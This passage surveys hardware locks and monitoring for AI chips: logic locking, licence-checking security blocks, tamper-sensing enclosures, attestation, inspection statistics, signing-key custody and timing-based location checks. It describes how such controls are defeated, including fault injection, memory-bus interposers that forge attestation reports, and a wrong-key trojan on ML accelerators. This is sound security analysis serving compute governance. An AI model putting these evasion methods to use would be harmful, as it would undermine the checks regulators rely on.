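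Each protected neuron needs 3.5 key bits, so a key of 7,168 bits covers 2,048 neurons. A key of that size added less than 0.1% to the computation. In the attack tests, the attacker had the locked weights and could compare their output with a working copy's. The best of three attacks put at most 86% of the neurons back in place when 256 were protected, and at most 38% when 8,192 were protected. When the researchers replaced the shuffling with HPNN's sign flips, the attacker recovered the entire key of one model.

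These attacks ran for no more than two hours on one workstation graphics card, and a company that wanted to steal a valuable model could use far more computing power. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough of it could train a replacement for the locked part to imitate its outputs. They also assume that nobody can read the key from the chip or run an unauthorised model on it. The second assumption doesn't suit an accelerator sold for general use.

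LLA could stop a stolen model from running on unapproved hardware. Unlike the chip locks in earlier sections, it doesn't limit an accelerator's ability to run or train other models, because its switches leave ordinary matrix calculations unchanged.

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) explores ways to tie a model to a device that has no protected key. Some methods check hardware traits such as the clock or how the device rounds numbers. Others only make the model slower or less accurate on the wrong device. That may deter casual copying, but an attacker who doesn't mind a slower model could still use the copy.

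A lock can also create a weakness. In *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*, Xu and Liu (2023) searched for a wrong key that would make a locked accelerator fail only on inputs chosen by an attacker. On their largest test design, one key reduced accuracy by 74% for those inputs but by only 1.7% on average for others, so an ordinary accuracy test might miss the sabotage.

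Locks can also make encryption chips leak their encryption keys. *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality* applied three kinds of lock to open-source encryption circuits and found that a single malicious locking key could expose more than 70% of the encryption key. The malicious key opened new paths through the gates added for the lock. Designers therefore have to control who can load a locking key, as well as keep the correct one secret.

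### New locks and new breaks

Researchers continue to publish new logic locks and break existing ones. *K-Gate Lock* (2025) uses several keys and encodes the circuit's inputs to hinder attackers who have a working chip. SCONE, also from 2025, adds extra inputs calculated from the original ones, which appears to give an attacker many more combinations to search. Saha, Nabeel and colleagues showed in *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking* (2026) that the extra inputs add no independent combinations, because the original inputs determine them. For the version that does the encoding on the chip, they recovered the exact encoding from the netlist in every case they tested.

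SCONE's encoding was linear, meaning each extra input was an XOR of original inputs. Saha and colleagues propose a non-linear replacement that resisted the attacks SCONE's designers considered. This is weak evidence of security, since SCONE had presumably resisted the same attacks.

Another approach makes each query harder for the solver instead of requiring more queries. *Late Breaking Results* (2024) gives the example of replacing ordinary gates with small programmable tables, which slow the solver more with each query. Liu and colleagues warn that circuits complicated enough to defeat a solver usually take up too much space. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* tries to save space by using ciphers meant for small devices.

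AI may speed up both the design and the breaking of locks. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) describes a system called LockForge that reads research papers and turns the locks they describe into working code. Other AI agents design a lock, run satisfiability attacks on it and revise it. An agent that tests only against those attacks could still produce a lock like Anti-SAT, which resists them but is easy to remove from the circuit.

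### The secret inside a working chip

*Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) describes the basic goal of logic locking as protecting a design during manufacture. A capability lock has to work after the sale, when the owner has a chip that already contains the key. In most logic locks the key never expires, so a smuggled chip that is already activated will keep working.

The key also has to reach the gates whenever the chip runs, even if the memory that stores it is secure. In *The Key is Left under the Mat*, Rahman, Tajik and colleagues used this exposure to read a key optically from a working 28-nanometre chip. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* argues that smaller circuits make such readings much harder. Most logic locks use the same internal key on every chip of a design, so reading it from one chip could cause a class break, unless each chip also needs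 its own activation message.

### How a security block checks a licence

Petrie's security blocks store no secret. To top up its allowance, each block sends a new 128-bit nonce to the authoriser, usually through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce with a private key kept off the chip. The block checks the signature with its wired-in public key and adds to the allowance only if the licence matches the current nonce.

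The owner can copy, delay or destroy these messages, but none of this produces a valid licence. Reading the whole circuit doesn't help either, because the public key can only check signatures. The satisfiability attack therefore has no hidden key to recover. Forging a signature with a solver would require breaking the signature scheme, which cryptographers have studied far more closely than any logic lock.

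Hard-wiring the public key prevents an owner from replacing it, which might be possible if the key were stored in fuses. But the authoriser can't replace it either, so if the private key were stolen, existing chips would never stop accepting licences signed with it.

Most of a block's circuitry is for checking signatures. Petrie cites a compact design with fewer than 9,000 gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator needs fewer than 100 gates and the rest of the block is simple, which explains the total of 40,000 given earlier. The share of an H100's 80 billion transistors follows from it:

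10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

This leaves out the wiring that carries nonces and licences around the chip. It also leaves little room in each block for defences against physical attacks, which was Ansari's objection. But a thousand blocks with 400,000 transistors each would still take up only 0.5% of the chip, so a designer could use fewer, better-protected blocks in the same area.

### How many licences it takes

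Petrie's estimate of 36 trillion licences assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, two licences a day for every block, and five years of use. Those numbers actually give a tenth as many:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 365 × 5 = 3.65 trillion

The figure of 36 trillion would be right if each chip had 10,000 blocks. The correction lowers the chance that a new nonce matches an old one from about 1 in 10^25 to 1 in 10^26, which makes the design look slightly safer. If all one billion blocks drew a new nonce every second, a match would take about three billion years on average.

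That result depends on the nonces being random. An attacker who could make the generators repeat nonces, perhaps by disturbing their power, could reuse old licences. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block, so an attacker would have to control all of them.

Having so many blocks also means the authoriser must sign more licences. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. A data centre would also have to send out the nonces, which total 16 kilobytes for a chip with 1,000 blocks and 160 kilobytes for one with 10,000. Petrie expects some operators to object, especially those who keep their machines disconnected from outside networks for security. Random numbers look much like encrypted data, so an operator couldn't easily tell whether a chip was hiding stolen information among its nonces.

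### Blocks that rely on different assumptions

Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block on one chip, so that a weakness in one kind wouldn't unlock the whole chip. One variant replaces the random number generator with a permanent identity number and a count of used licences. Daily licences for five years would need about 1,800 one-time-writable bits in every block, and Petrie allows 2,000. Writing those bits requires a high voltage from outside the block. If an attacker could cut off that voltage, the block might fail to record a licence as used.

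Another variant guards against a future quantum computer that could forge today's common signatures. It stores a secret 256-bit key in each block and checks licences with a conventional cipher. This brings back the weakness of logic locking, because a working chip again holds a secret. If each block has its own key, a stolen key unlocks only that block.

A third variant uses no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and a valid licence must contain the 50 bits that the nonce selects. Petrie expects monthly licences and some restarts to add up to about 100 licences in five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 of the bits. An attacker would then know about half of any 50 bits selected and would have to guess the other 25. Petrie estimates that this would take 2^25 seconds, or about a year, with a one-second delay per guess.

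An attacker who got a new nonce after every wrong guess could do better. Each requested bit is either already known or a coin toss, so the attacker gets it right three times in four on average:

chance of guessing all 50 = (3/4)^50 ≈ 1 in 1.8 million

At one guess a second, that takes about 20 days on average instead of a year, because some nonces happen to select mostly known bits. A successful guess gains only a month of use, so guessing for 20 days might be worthwhile even though guessing for a year would not. A block that kept the same nonce until it received a valid licence, even after a restart, would prevent this. Longer licences that revealed more bits would also prevent it, provided the block stored a longer secret.

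### Two ways of building in a lock

| | Logic locking | Petrie's main security block |
|---|---|---|
| Main opponent | A foundry that makes extra chips | An owner who has the chip |
| Authorisation | Usually once, after manufacture | Repeated while the chip is in use |
| Secret on a working chip | The unlocking key | None |
| Without authorisation | Wrong answers, sometimes very rarely | An essential function stops |
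| Testing so far | Years of published attacks | No chip built |

Logic locking is further along in practice than security blocks. Liu and colleagues mention a locked processor already on sale when they did their research. But logic locking's long testing record mostly concerns keeping a design from a foundry, while security blocks are designed for the problem a capability lock has to solve.

They do share one difficulty, which is that neural networks tolerate errors. Petrie says that a block could control either addition or data routing. If a locked block only made sums wrong, an owner might be able to leave some blocks locked and still get useful answers from a model, as happened with HPNN's sign flips. A locked block that stopped data from being routed would be harder to ignore, because the calculation couldn't finish. An owner might also use only the unlocked parts of the chip and accept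 a lower speed.

### Are thousands of locks stronger than one?

In computer security, an attacker usually needs to succeed only once. Petrie argues that security blocks reverse this advantage, because an attacker would have to defeat most of them. The argument holds up well for attacks that take separate effort for each block, such as physically editing the circuit.

This design is much weaker against a flaw that all the blocks share. If the licence check had such a flaw, the factory would copy it into every block, and one attack could unlock them all. Flawed firmware can be updated, but these circuits are permanent. Using several kinds of block would help, because an attacker would have to break each kind. But more designs also mean more chances of a fault that stops a legitimate owner's chip from working.

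The blocks also share a power supply. Suppose a voltage disturbance reaches them all at once and gives each a 1.4% chance of wrongly accepting a licence, the success rate for voltage and clock attacks in the fault-injection survey discussed earlier. The chance that one disturbance opens all 1,000 blocks is practically zero. But a block that has accepted a false licence keeps its allowance while the attacker tries again, so the number still locked after t attempts is:

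1,000 × 0.986^t

This falls to one block after about 490 attempts. With 10,000 blocks it takes about 650, so ten times as many blocks require only a third more attempts. The 1.4% comes from experiments on other chips. Petrie's blocks would check licences at random moments to make each attempt less likely to work. Petrie also suggests circuits that detect a disturbance and reset the allowance to zero. If these worked reliably, the attacker would keep losing the blocks already opened, which would protect the chip far more than adding blocks.

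Redundancy also creates a problem for honest owners. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing permanently, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one that never worked. Chipmakers could presumably switch off the affected parts, as they do with other faulty units, but an owner might then use that feature to bypass locked blocks.

Ansari sees redundancy as the design's main strength, but points out that the blocks are spread across the chip with no protective enclosure around them. The alternative is a single security processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect physically but opens the whole chip if it fails. Ansari leans towards the enclosure for uses that need high assurance. Even a small test chip with a few hundred security blocks could inform this choice by showing whether a single disturbance tends to open many blocks together.

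## Tampering with sealed and self-reporting chips

The owner of a locked chip can work in private for months, practise on spare chips and repeat an attack as often as necessary, whereas someone who attacks a computer over a network gets a limited number of tries before its operator notices. The owner also controls the power supply, memory and cables, so the lock can't rely on anything outside the chip's package.

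### Five kinds of physical attack

Fault injection disturbs a chip so that it makes an error at a critical moment, as happened with the Xbox One and the CMP 170HX. Finding the right timing and strength for the disturbance takes a long search, which *GlitchLab* (2026) automates. In its threat model, the attacker needs access to the circuit board and power supply, but not source code, debugging tools or an existing map of the chip's weak points.

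In a side-channel attack, the attacker works out a secret by measuring things like the chip's power use or the time a calculation takes. Petrie's main security blocks hold no secret, so there is nothing for the attacker to extract from them. A chip that signs reports about itself is more exposed because it must hold a private key.

Probing reads signals inside the chip, for example with fine needles or a laser. Circuit editing uses an ion beam to cut and reconnect the wiring. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* describes the tools for both as failure-analysis equipment, which chipmakers use to find out why a chip doesn't work. An attacker can also put a device on the memory bus, the set of wires between a processor and its memory. This breaks the assumption that encrypted data are safe once they leave the processor.

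| Attack | Rough equipment cost | Skill | What helps with the next chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | $50 to more than $50,000 | Hobbyist for voltage, specialist for lasers | Settings that worked, but each chip needs wiring up |
| Side channels | Hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars | Electronics and statistics | The method, and the secret itself if chips share it |
| Probing | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Specialist | Knowledge of the layout, and any shared secret |
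| Circuit editing | Up to a million dollars or more | Specialist | Knowledge of where to cut, but none of the labour |
| Memory-bus device | Under €50 to about $1,000 | Hobbyist | The device, and a stolen key that can sign for other machines |

The fault-injection costs come from the survey discussed earlier. The costs for side channels, probing and circuit editing are only rough, order-of-magnitude figures. An attacker can rent time on the most expensive machines instead of buying them.

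### Tesla's seat heaters

Tesla has sold cars with rear seat heaters that worked only if the customer paid to activate them. In 2023 Christian Werling, Niclas Kühnapfel and Hans Niklas Jacob of the Technical University of Berlin, working with Oleg Drokin, explained at the Black Hat security conference how they had taken control of the AMD-based computer behind Tesla's dashboard. They used cheap equipment to disturb the voltage of the security processor that checks the computer's start-up code. This let them run their own software, which could turn on paid features such as the seat heaters. Tesla couldn't fix the weakness with an update because it was in AMD's hardware.

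An attacker has to wire into each car's computer separately, so the attack spreads slowly. But the team also found a way to extract the key that identifies a car to Tesla's servers, which would let someone transfer the car's identity to another computer. Copying an identity is a more serious problem for AI chips than for cars, because regulators may have to rely on what the chips report about themselves.

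### How a machine reports on itself

The most developed systems for this are trusted execution environments, the sealed-off areas inside processors mentioned earlier. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that they separate control of the chip, which a cloud company may run, from control of its security and of the customer's data. They work roughly as follows:

1. The processor encrypts the sealed area's memory with keys that the operating system never has.
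2. As software loads into the area, the hardware takes a measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes.
3. The hardware signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. An outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one before trusting the machine.

Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the sealed area to its accelerators. The accelerator signs its own report, which the outsider checks together with the report from the server's main processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also describes encrypted links between several accelerators. In April, Ansari had named the lack of multi-chip support as the main limitation, since large training runs use thousands of chips. But *C8s* (2026) points out that attestation still depends on trusting the main processor,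 which Intel or AMD usually makes.

### Three attacks on encrypted memory

Intel and AMD server processors encrypt data with a secret key and the data's memory address:

stored text = E(key, address, data)

The key and address don't change, so the same data written to the same place always produce the same encrypted text. Someone watching the memory bus can't read the data but can see when a value repeats, and repetitions can eventually reveal a secret. Intel's earlier design for PCs prevented this by mixing in a value that changed with every write. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* (2026) that Intel gave up such protections to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

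In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, used in newer servers |
| Interposer | Only watches | Redirects memory addresses | Only watches |
| Equipment cost | Up to about $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
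| Main result | Extracted Intel attestation keys | Read and changed protected memory | Forged reports from fully updated Intel machines |

The upper figure for WireTap comes from Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025), which gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for WireTap and Battering RAM together. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the Battering RAM team works, says the attack leaves no trace. Battering RAM makes two memory addresses lead to the same place, so an attacker can use one to reach data protected under the other. After a similar attack in 2024, AMD added a check for duplicate addresses when the machine starts, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), but Battering RAM can create its duplicates later, while the machine is running.

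Earlier researchers had estimated that equipment for watching a memory bus cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that had every security update, which let them sign false reports for any other machine. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged report passed at Intel's highest trust level despite containing nonsensical measurements, and the attack takes about 15 minutes.

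The team also used the forged reports to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing without needing to extract a key from an Nvidia chip. They presented a genuine report from an accelerator in a different computer as their own. They could then run AI software without protection while passing Nvidia's check.

TEE.fail affects some capability locks more than others. Suppose a regulator renews a licence only after an H100 proves that it has the latest firmware. The H100 signs that report with its own key, which TEE.fail doesn't reveal. Attaching an interposer to an accelerator would also be much harder, because the memory chips are inside the accelerator's package. But if the regulator wants to know how much training a server has done, and software on the main processor keeps the count, someone who has stolen the processor's key could report any number.

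Each Intel key belongs to one processor, so stealing it doesn't expose the keys of others. But a thief can still use it to sign reports for thousands of unprotected machines. A regulator could catch careless use of a stolen key by noticing that one processor had apparently done the work of thousands, but only if the regulator kept a list of processors and compared their reports. Theft does more damage when machines share a key. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all held the same master key. Getting that key from one machine exposed the confidential data of the whole network.

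### "Out of scope"

Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its server memory encryption had never covered attackers with an interposer, and that it would not list the attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws. It recommended an integrity mode on newer processors, which helps against redirected addresses. TEE.fail then showed that watching the bus also worked on those processors, but Intel kept its position in a second statement (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, because its protections did not cover such attacks either.

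*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, and that none of the three companies makes the exclusion prominent. But Nvidia's own account of its secure mode, discussed earlier, excludes only sophisticated physical attacks. A hobbyist's $1,000 device is hardly sophisticated, although the device attacked Intel's part of the system.

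Excluding physical attacks is reasonable in a cloud data centre. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that customers there trust the company not to tamper with its machines physically, even though they don't trust its software. With a capability lock, however, the party suspected of tampering may own the data centre. Researchers who design reports specifically for AI have mostly kept the exclusion. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about AI models, leaves out memory-bus devices and swapped accelerators.

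### Proving who holds the machine

Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing processors through an update, according to Chuang and colleagues. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) sees no realistic prospect of a hardware fix soon and instead proposes proving which organisation manages a machine. The organisation signs a certificate containing the processor's permanent identity number, and an outsider compares that number with the one in the machine's report. The extra check takes about five milliseconds.

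Intel has released a similar system for its own processors, and AMD offers special signing keys to registered cloud companies. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of machines' locations. Its members can see a machine in person before adding it, and each addition needs a majority vote.

These schemes would help a regulator who trusts a cloud company but not its customers. They can't protect against the company itself, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines.

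### The guarantee processor

A lock on hardware needs physical protection if the hardware is controlled by an owner who isn't trusted. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes flexHEG, a design that seals an accelerator and its memory in an enclosure with a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor. The designers want the guarantee processor to be open source so that rival governments could inspect it for backdoors.

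The guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world. It can see all the data and instructions that go in or out, and some of what is happening inside the accelerator. It also encrypts outgoing data. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate the cost of encryption as a share of an H100's computing power, assuming about 75 operations per byte:

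share = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15 operations per second)

This comes to about 3% for the fast links between accelerators and 0.5% for the connection to the host computer. Encrypting the traffic between the accelerator and its memory would take about 11%, but keeping the memory inside the enclosure could make that unnecessary.

Each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to its results, recording how many operations went into them, so that a training run can be measured. The next device adds its own operations to the count and passes the total on. When training ends, the developer can prove that the model took less than a certain amount of computing without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model.

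The guarantee processor can also enforce rules. It could refuse to run large jobs without a current licence, limit how many accelerators work together, or stop training if a model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities. It could also block the accelerator if the owner failed to install a firmware update about every three months. It can't detect a user's intent, because searching a program for security flaws involves the same computation whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

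### What happens when someone opens the enclosure

A fine conductive mesh embedded in the enclosure's walls can reveal an intruder, because cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties. Other sensors can detect lasers, voltage disturbances and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps the sensors running when the owner disconnects the power.

When the sensors detect tampering, the device wipes its secrets, including the private key that signs its reports. This is enough for a device that only reports, because it can no longer produce a valid report. With a lock, however, the owner could remove the guarantee processor and use the accelerator without it, so the design has an optional second step that destroys the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest a voltage surge from charged capacitors, permanent changes to thousands or millions of tiny fuse-like bits, or a small amount of nanothermite,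 a material that burns intensely hot. The tamper circuits would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

A gentler option is to encrypt the accelerator's firmware with a key derived from the enclosure's physical properties, so that opening the enclosure makes the firmware unreadable. Petrie and Aarne see a serious weakness in this, because an attacker would need only one readable copy of the firmware to revive every accelerator, and a single employee of the chipmaker could leak it.

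### The designers' doubts

Enclosures of this kind already protect specialised encryption devices. Petrie and Aarne count four products with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard and know of no public break of any of them. Cambridge researchers extracted a key from an older IBM device in 2001, but they did it by exploiting a flaw in its commands, without opening the enclosure. Likewise, even a perfect enclosure would not protect a guarantee processor with faulty software.

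AI accelerators are harder to enclose because each can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure to cool them, and an attacker could use any opening to get in.

Repairs are another difficulty for sealed enclosures. Petrie and Aarne cite the training of Meta's Llama 3, which used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, or about one per 1,850 chip-days. If every interruption meant opening an enclosure, a box with one chip would need opening about every five years and a sealed rack of 72 chips about every 26 days. The real rate would be lower, since many faults don't need a repair. Still, large enclosures would need spare chips inside, and each successful break-in would give an attacker access to more chips.

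FlexHEG devices were originally meant to enforce agreed rules without reporting their location or activity to any authority. The four designers concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first, because nobody could justify so much trust in seals and software that had never faced determined attackers in the field. The designers expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of who owns each device and where it is.

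Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that versions built into new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace unprotected chips in leading AI development. In April 2026, Ansari still rated the design as needing research and development.

### Seals and inspectors

If inspectors are going to visit anyway, the enclosure only has to show that somebody got in, not keep every intruder out. Ansari argues that this is the right standard for AI hardware and compares it with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines inspections of nuclear sites with records and surveillance. A seal that only shows tampering probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, so it would be quicker to build. Ansari rates physical inspection as possible now, although it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

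Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If an owner has tampered with a share p of the chips and inspectors examine n of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an owner has tampered with 100 of its 10,000 chips, inspectors who examine 300 have about a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip. If the owner has tampered with only ten, the chance falls to about 26%. Inspection is therefore well suited to enforcing limits on large training runs, which require many chips. It is a poor way to protect secret model weights, because a thief may need to open only one device.

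The calculation assumes that tampering always leaves a visible mark. If the seals revealed only one intrusion in five, the chance of catching the owner with 100 altered chips would fall from 95% to about 45%. Petrie and Aarne mention that researchers have found ways to defeat some Cold War seals. An owner could also remove an interposer like the one in Battering RAM before the inspectors arrived, unless a seal covered the memory slots.

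Petrie and Aarne expect whistleblowers to make large-scale tampering riskier, because it takes many people. They cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped cheat on emissions tests. But the example is also evidence against their view, since the cheating went on for years before outside tests exposed it.

Petrie and Aarne note that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days, and a run of that length could start and finish between quarterly inspections. Inspectors might still find the broken seals, but only after the model had been trained.

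### Chips that nobody can inspect

Seals don't help if inspectors can't find the chip, and O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that middlemen have diverted AI chips to restricted countries on a large scale. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator could regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that investigators could follow up on any that stopped sending it. This would show that a chip was missing but not where it had gone.

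Expiring licences would help more, because a regulator could refuse to renew them for chips that hadn't passed inspection. Smugglers would then have to break the lock to keep using a chip, and the prospect of leaving broken seals wouldn't deter them. The enclosure would therefore have to withstand the attack or destroy the accelerator before they broke the lock.

Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but they can't estimate the cost of defeating each additional device. For an attacker with thousands of smuggled chips, that cost matters more than the cost of the first break. An attack that took a specialist a week per chip would need about 200 specialist-years for 10,000 chips. If the attacker found a fault that a machine could exploit in minutes, the enclosures would barely slow them down.

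## Who holds the keys to a chip lock

An attacker with a valid licence does not need to open an enclosure or disturb a power supply. The licensing schemes described so far accept any licence with the right digital signature, so whoever holds the private key decides which owners can use their chips and for how long.

The holder of the key can refuse to renew a chip owner's licence, though the key doesn't let them read the owner's data. Under Petrie's example licence, a company with a billion dollars' worth of accelerators would need the holder's approval about every eight days. The holder could charge for renewals, favour one company over its rivals or cut off a whole country during a trade dispute.

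If the lock is in firmware, the chipmaker's firmware signing key matters at least as much as the licence key. With the signing key, the chipmaker can approve an update that removes the licence check or one that permanently stops the chip. A government that held only the licence key would still depend on the chipmaker to keep the signing key safe.

### A stolen key

A private key is a number, often only 32 bytes long. A thief can copy it and leave the original in place, so the signer may not notice. In 2022, hackers broke into Nvidia and demanded that it remove its mining limiter. They also took certificates for signing Nvidia's Windows software, which criminals then used to make malware look like Nvidia's. Those certificates didn't control the firmware on Nvidia's chips, but the theft shows that a leading chipmaker can lose signing keys.

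A thief with the licence key could set up a website where owners typed in a chip's identity number or latest nonce and got a licence back. This class break would require no skill from the owners. The signer could issue a firmware update with a new public key, but only owners who were still obeying the rules would have a reason to install it. Petrie's security blocks could not get a new key this way because their public key is wired in.

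### Nobody to sign

A fire or a failed storage device could destroy the only copy of the key, and then no one could sign new licences. If a million chips ran on eight-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, about 125,000 would stop each day, and all would be idle after eight days unless their owners had saved spare licences. A cut cable or a war could have the same effect on one country's chips. A signer who turned hostile could choose which chips to stop.

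Even a well-run signing system can be unavailable for days. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system, keeps its master signing key in safes and brings several people together to use it. In February 2020 it postponed one of these meetings because a safe wouldn't open. The delay did no harm because ICANN signs months ahead, but a signer who issued chip licences that far ahead could not stop a chip quickly.

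A signer can prepare for a lost key by building a second public key into every chip and keeping the matching private key in a vault elsewhere. The second key helps much less after a theft, because each chip must also receive an order to reject the stolen key, and the chip's owner can block that order.

### Four ways to protect the key

A hardware security module is a sealed device that creates a private key and signs messages without ever releasing the key. This makes the key very hard to copy, but an intruder who controls the computer connected to the module can still use it to sign false licences. Petrie's firmware licences don't need a nonce, so the intruder could prepare them in advance. A year's supply for 10,000 A100s is about 450,000 licences. A system that signed 23,000 a second, the rate Petrie's security blocks would need, could produce them in 20 seconds. Requiring a nonce would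 force the intruder to come back for every renewal. The module can also fail, so the signer needs a backup, which gives thieves a second target.

Several organisations can instead share the power to sign. Suppose that each of five key holders has a 5% chance of losing a key to a thief in a given year and a 5% chance of becoming unable to sign. If these events are independent, the risks depend on how many signatures a licence needs:

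| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can issue licences | Chance that nobody else can |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with a single key holder | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring three of the five makes both failures about 40 times less likely than with a single holder. But the figures are far too optimistic if all five use the same model of security module, since one flaw could expose every key. People also couldn't check thousands of licences a second, so their computers would sign automatically for any chip on an approved list. An attacker who could add chips to that list wouldn't need to steal a key. If the five holders were governments, any three could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

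A chipmaker can limit the damage from a stolen key by giving each batch of chips its own key. If a million chips were split into batches of 10,000, a thief who stole one key could unlock only 1% of them. But 10,000 chips may be all that a secret AI project needs, and smugglers would look for chips from the exposed batch. One break-in could also expose all 100 keys if the signer kept them together. Having more keys makes it more likely that at least one is lost. If each key had a 1% chance of loss per year, the chance of losing at least one in a year would be 63%. Separate keys are also harder to use with security blocks, because changing a wired-in key for each batch means changing the patterns that the factory uses to make the chip.

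A grace period lets a chip keep running for a while after its licence expires, which gives the signer time to repair a fault. But the chip can't distinguish a broken connection from a deliberate refusal to renew the licence, so a smuggler gets the same extra time. A 30-day grace period on top of an eight-day licence could give an unauthorised owner 38 days, about two-thirds of the time DeepSeek needed to train V3. The chip must permanently record that it has used its grace period, or the owner could get another by restarting the chip.

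None of these measures protects an owner from a signer who has the keys, follows the procedures and refuses to sign. Foreign buyers have good reason to worry about this.

### The dispute over backdoors

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors (hidden means of access) in the H20, a slower AI chip that Nvidia designed for China. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal their location or be disabled remotely. The US government had reversed a restriction on H20 sales to China only weeks earlier. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors.

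Nvidia also opposed adding such features in future, under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argued that hackers and hostile governments would exploit them. This is a strong argument against a secret switch. It also applies to an openly documented licence system, since a hostile signer or someone with a stolen key could use the system against legitimate owners.

Nvidia can deny that its H20 chip has a kill switch, but proving it is harder because outsiders can't easily inspect everything the chip's firmware does. Nvidia also signs that firmware and could add a way to disable the chip in a later update, although it would be hard to reach machines whose owner refused updates and kept them offline. A Chinese customer therefore has to trust that Nvidia won't disable the chips and that the US government won't force it to.

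CSIS warns that this kind of distrust could send buyers to other suppliers. It cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have cancelled or reconsidered purchases of the American F-35 fighter partly because they feared American control through its software. The jet's rising cost also influenced them, so the case doesn't show how many customers a chip lock alone would drive away.

CSIS also compares chip security rules with the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that let the government decode users' messages. The government planned to share authorisation by splitting each device's decoding key between two agencies. But both agencies were part of the US government, so the split did little to reassure foreign buyers. The government abandoned the project after a public backlash.

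Supporters of chip security rules reply that checking a chip's location is nothing like this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of a bill in Congress, argues that a location check can't read the owner's data, slow the chip or turn it off. That is true of location checks, but not of expiring licences. Much of the dispute is about whether a government that started with location checks would later add a way to disable chips.

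The Action Fund also quotes Nvidia's own statement that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." The quote supports the Action Fund's case less than the group suggests, because an owner couldn't freely switch off a check that the law required.

### Finding a chip by timing its replies

To check a chip's location, a server at a known site (a landmark server) sends the chip a nonce and times how long the chip takes to sign it with its private key and return it. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres. If a smuggler moved the chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres away, its replies to a server in Singapore would take at least 17 milliseconds. Replies to several servers narrow the location further. The owner can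 make the chip seem farther from a server by delaying its replies, but can't make it seem nearer.

CSIS reports that critics say owners could fake a chip's location with artificial delays or with a VPN, a service that makes a computer appear to be somewhere else. A VPN can hide the chip's internet address, but it slows the chip's reply. Dorsey (2026) points out in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that delays enlarge the area where the chip could be, and that an unusually large area would look suspicious. An ordinary slow network would look much the same, though, so investigators would need other evidence.

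The method depends on the chip's private key staying inside the chip. An attacker who extracted the key could use an ordinary computer in Singapore to respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. The attack on Intel's memory encryption described in the previous section shows that attackers can extract such keys from server processors, although it didn't extract one from an Nvidia accelerator.

A missing reply is ambiguous too, because some data centres keep their machines off outside networks for security, and large cloud companies rarely run every chip they own at once. If 1% of a million exported chips were offline for ordinary reasons, investigators would have 10,000 missing replies to explain. A reply shows only where the chip is. Critics point out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor over the internet.

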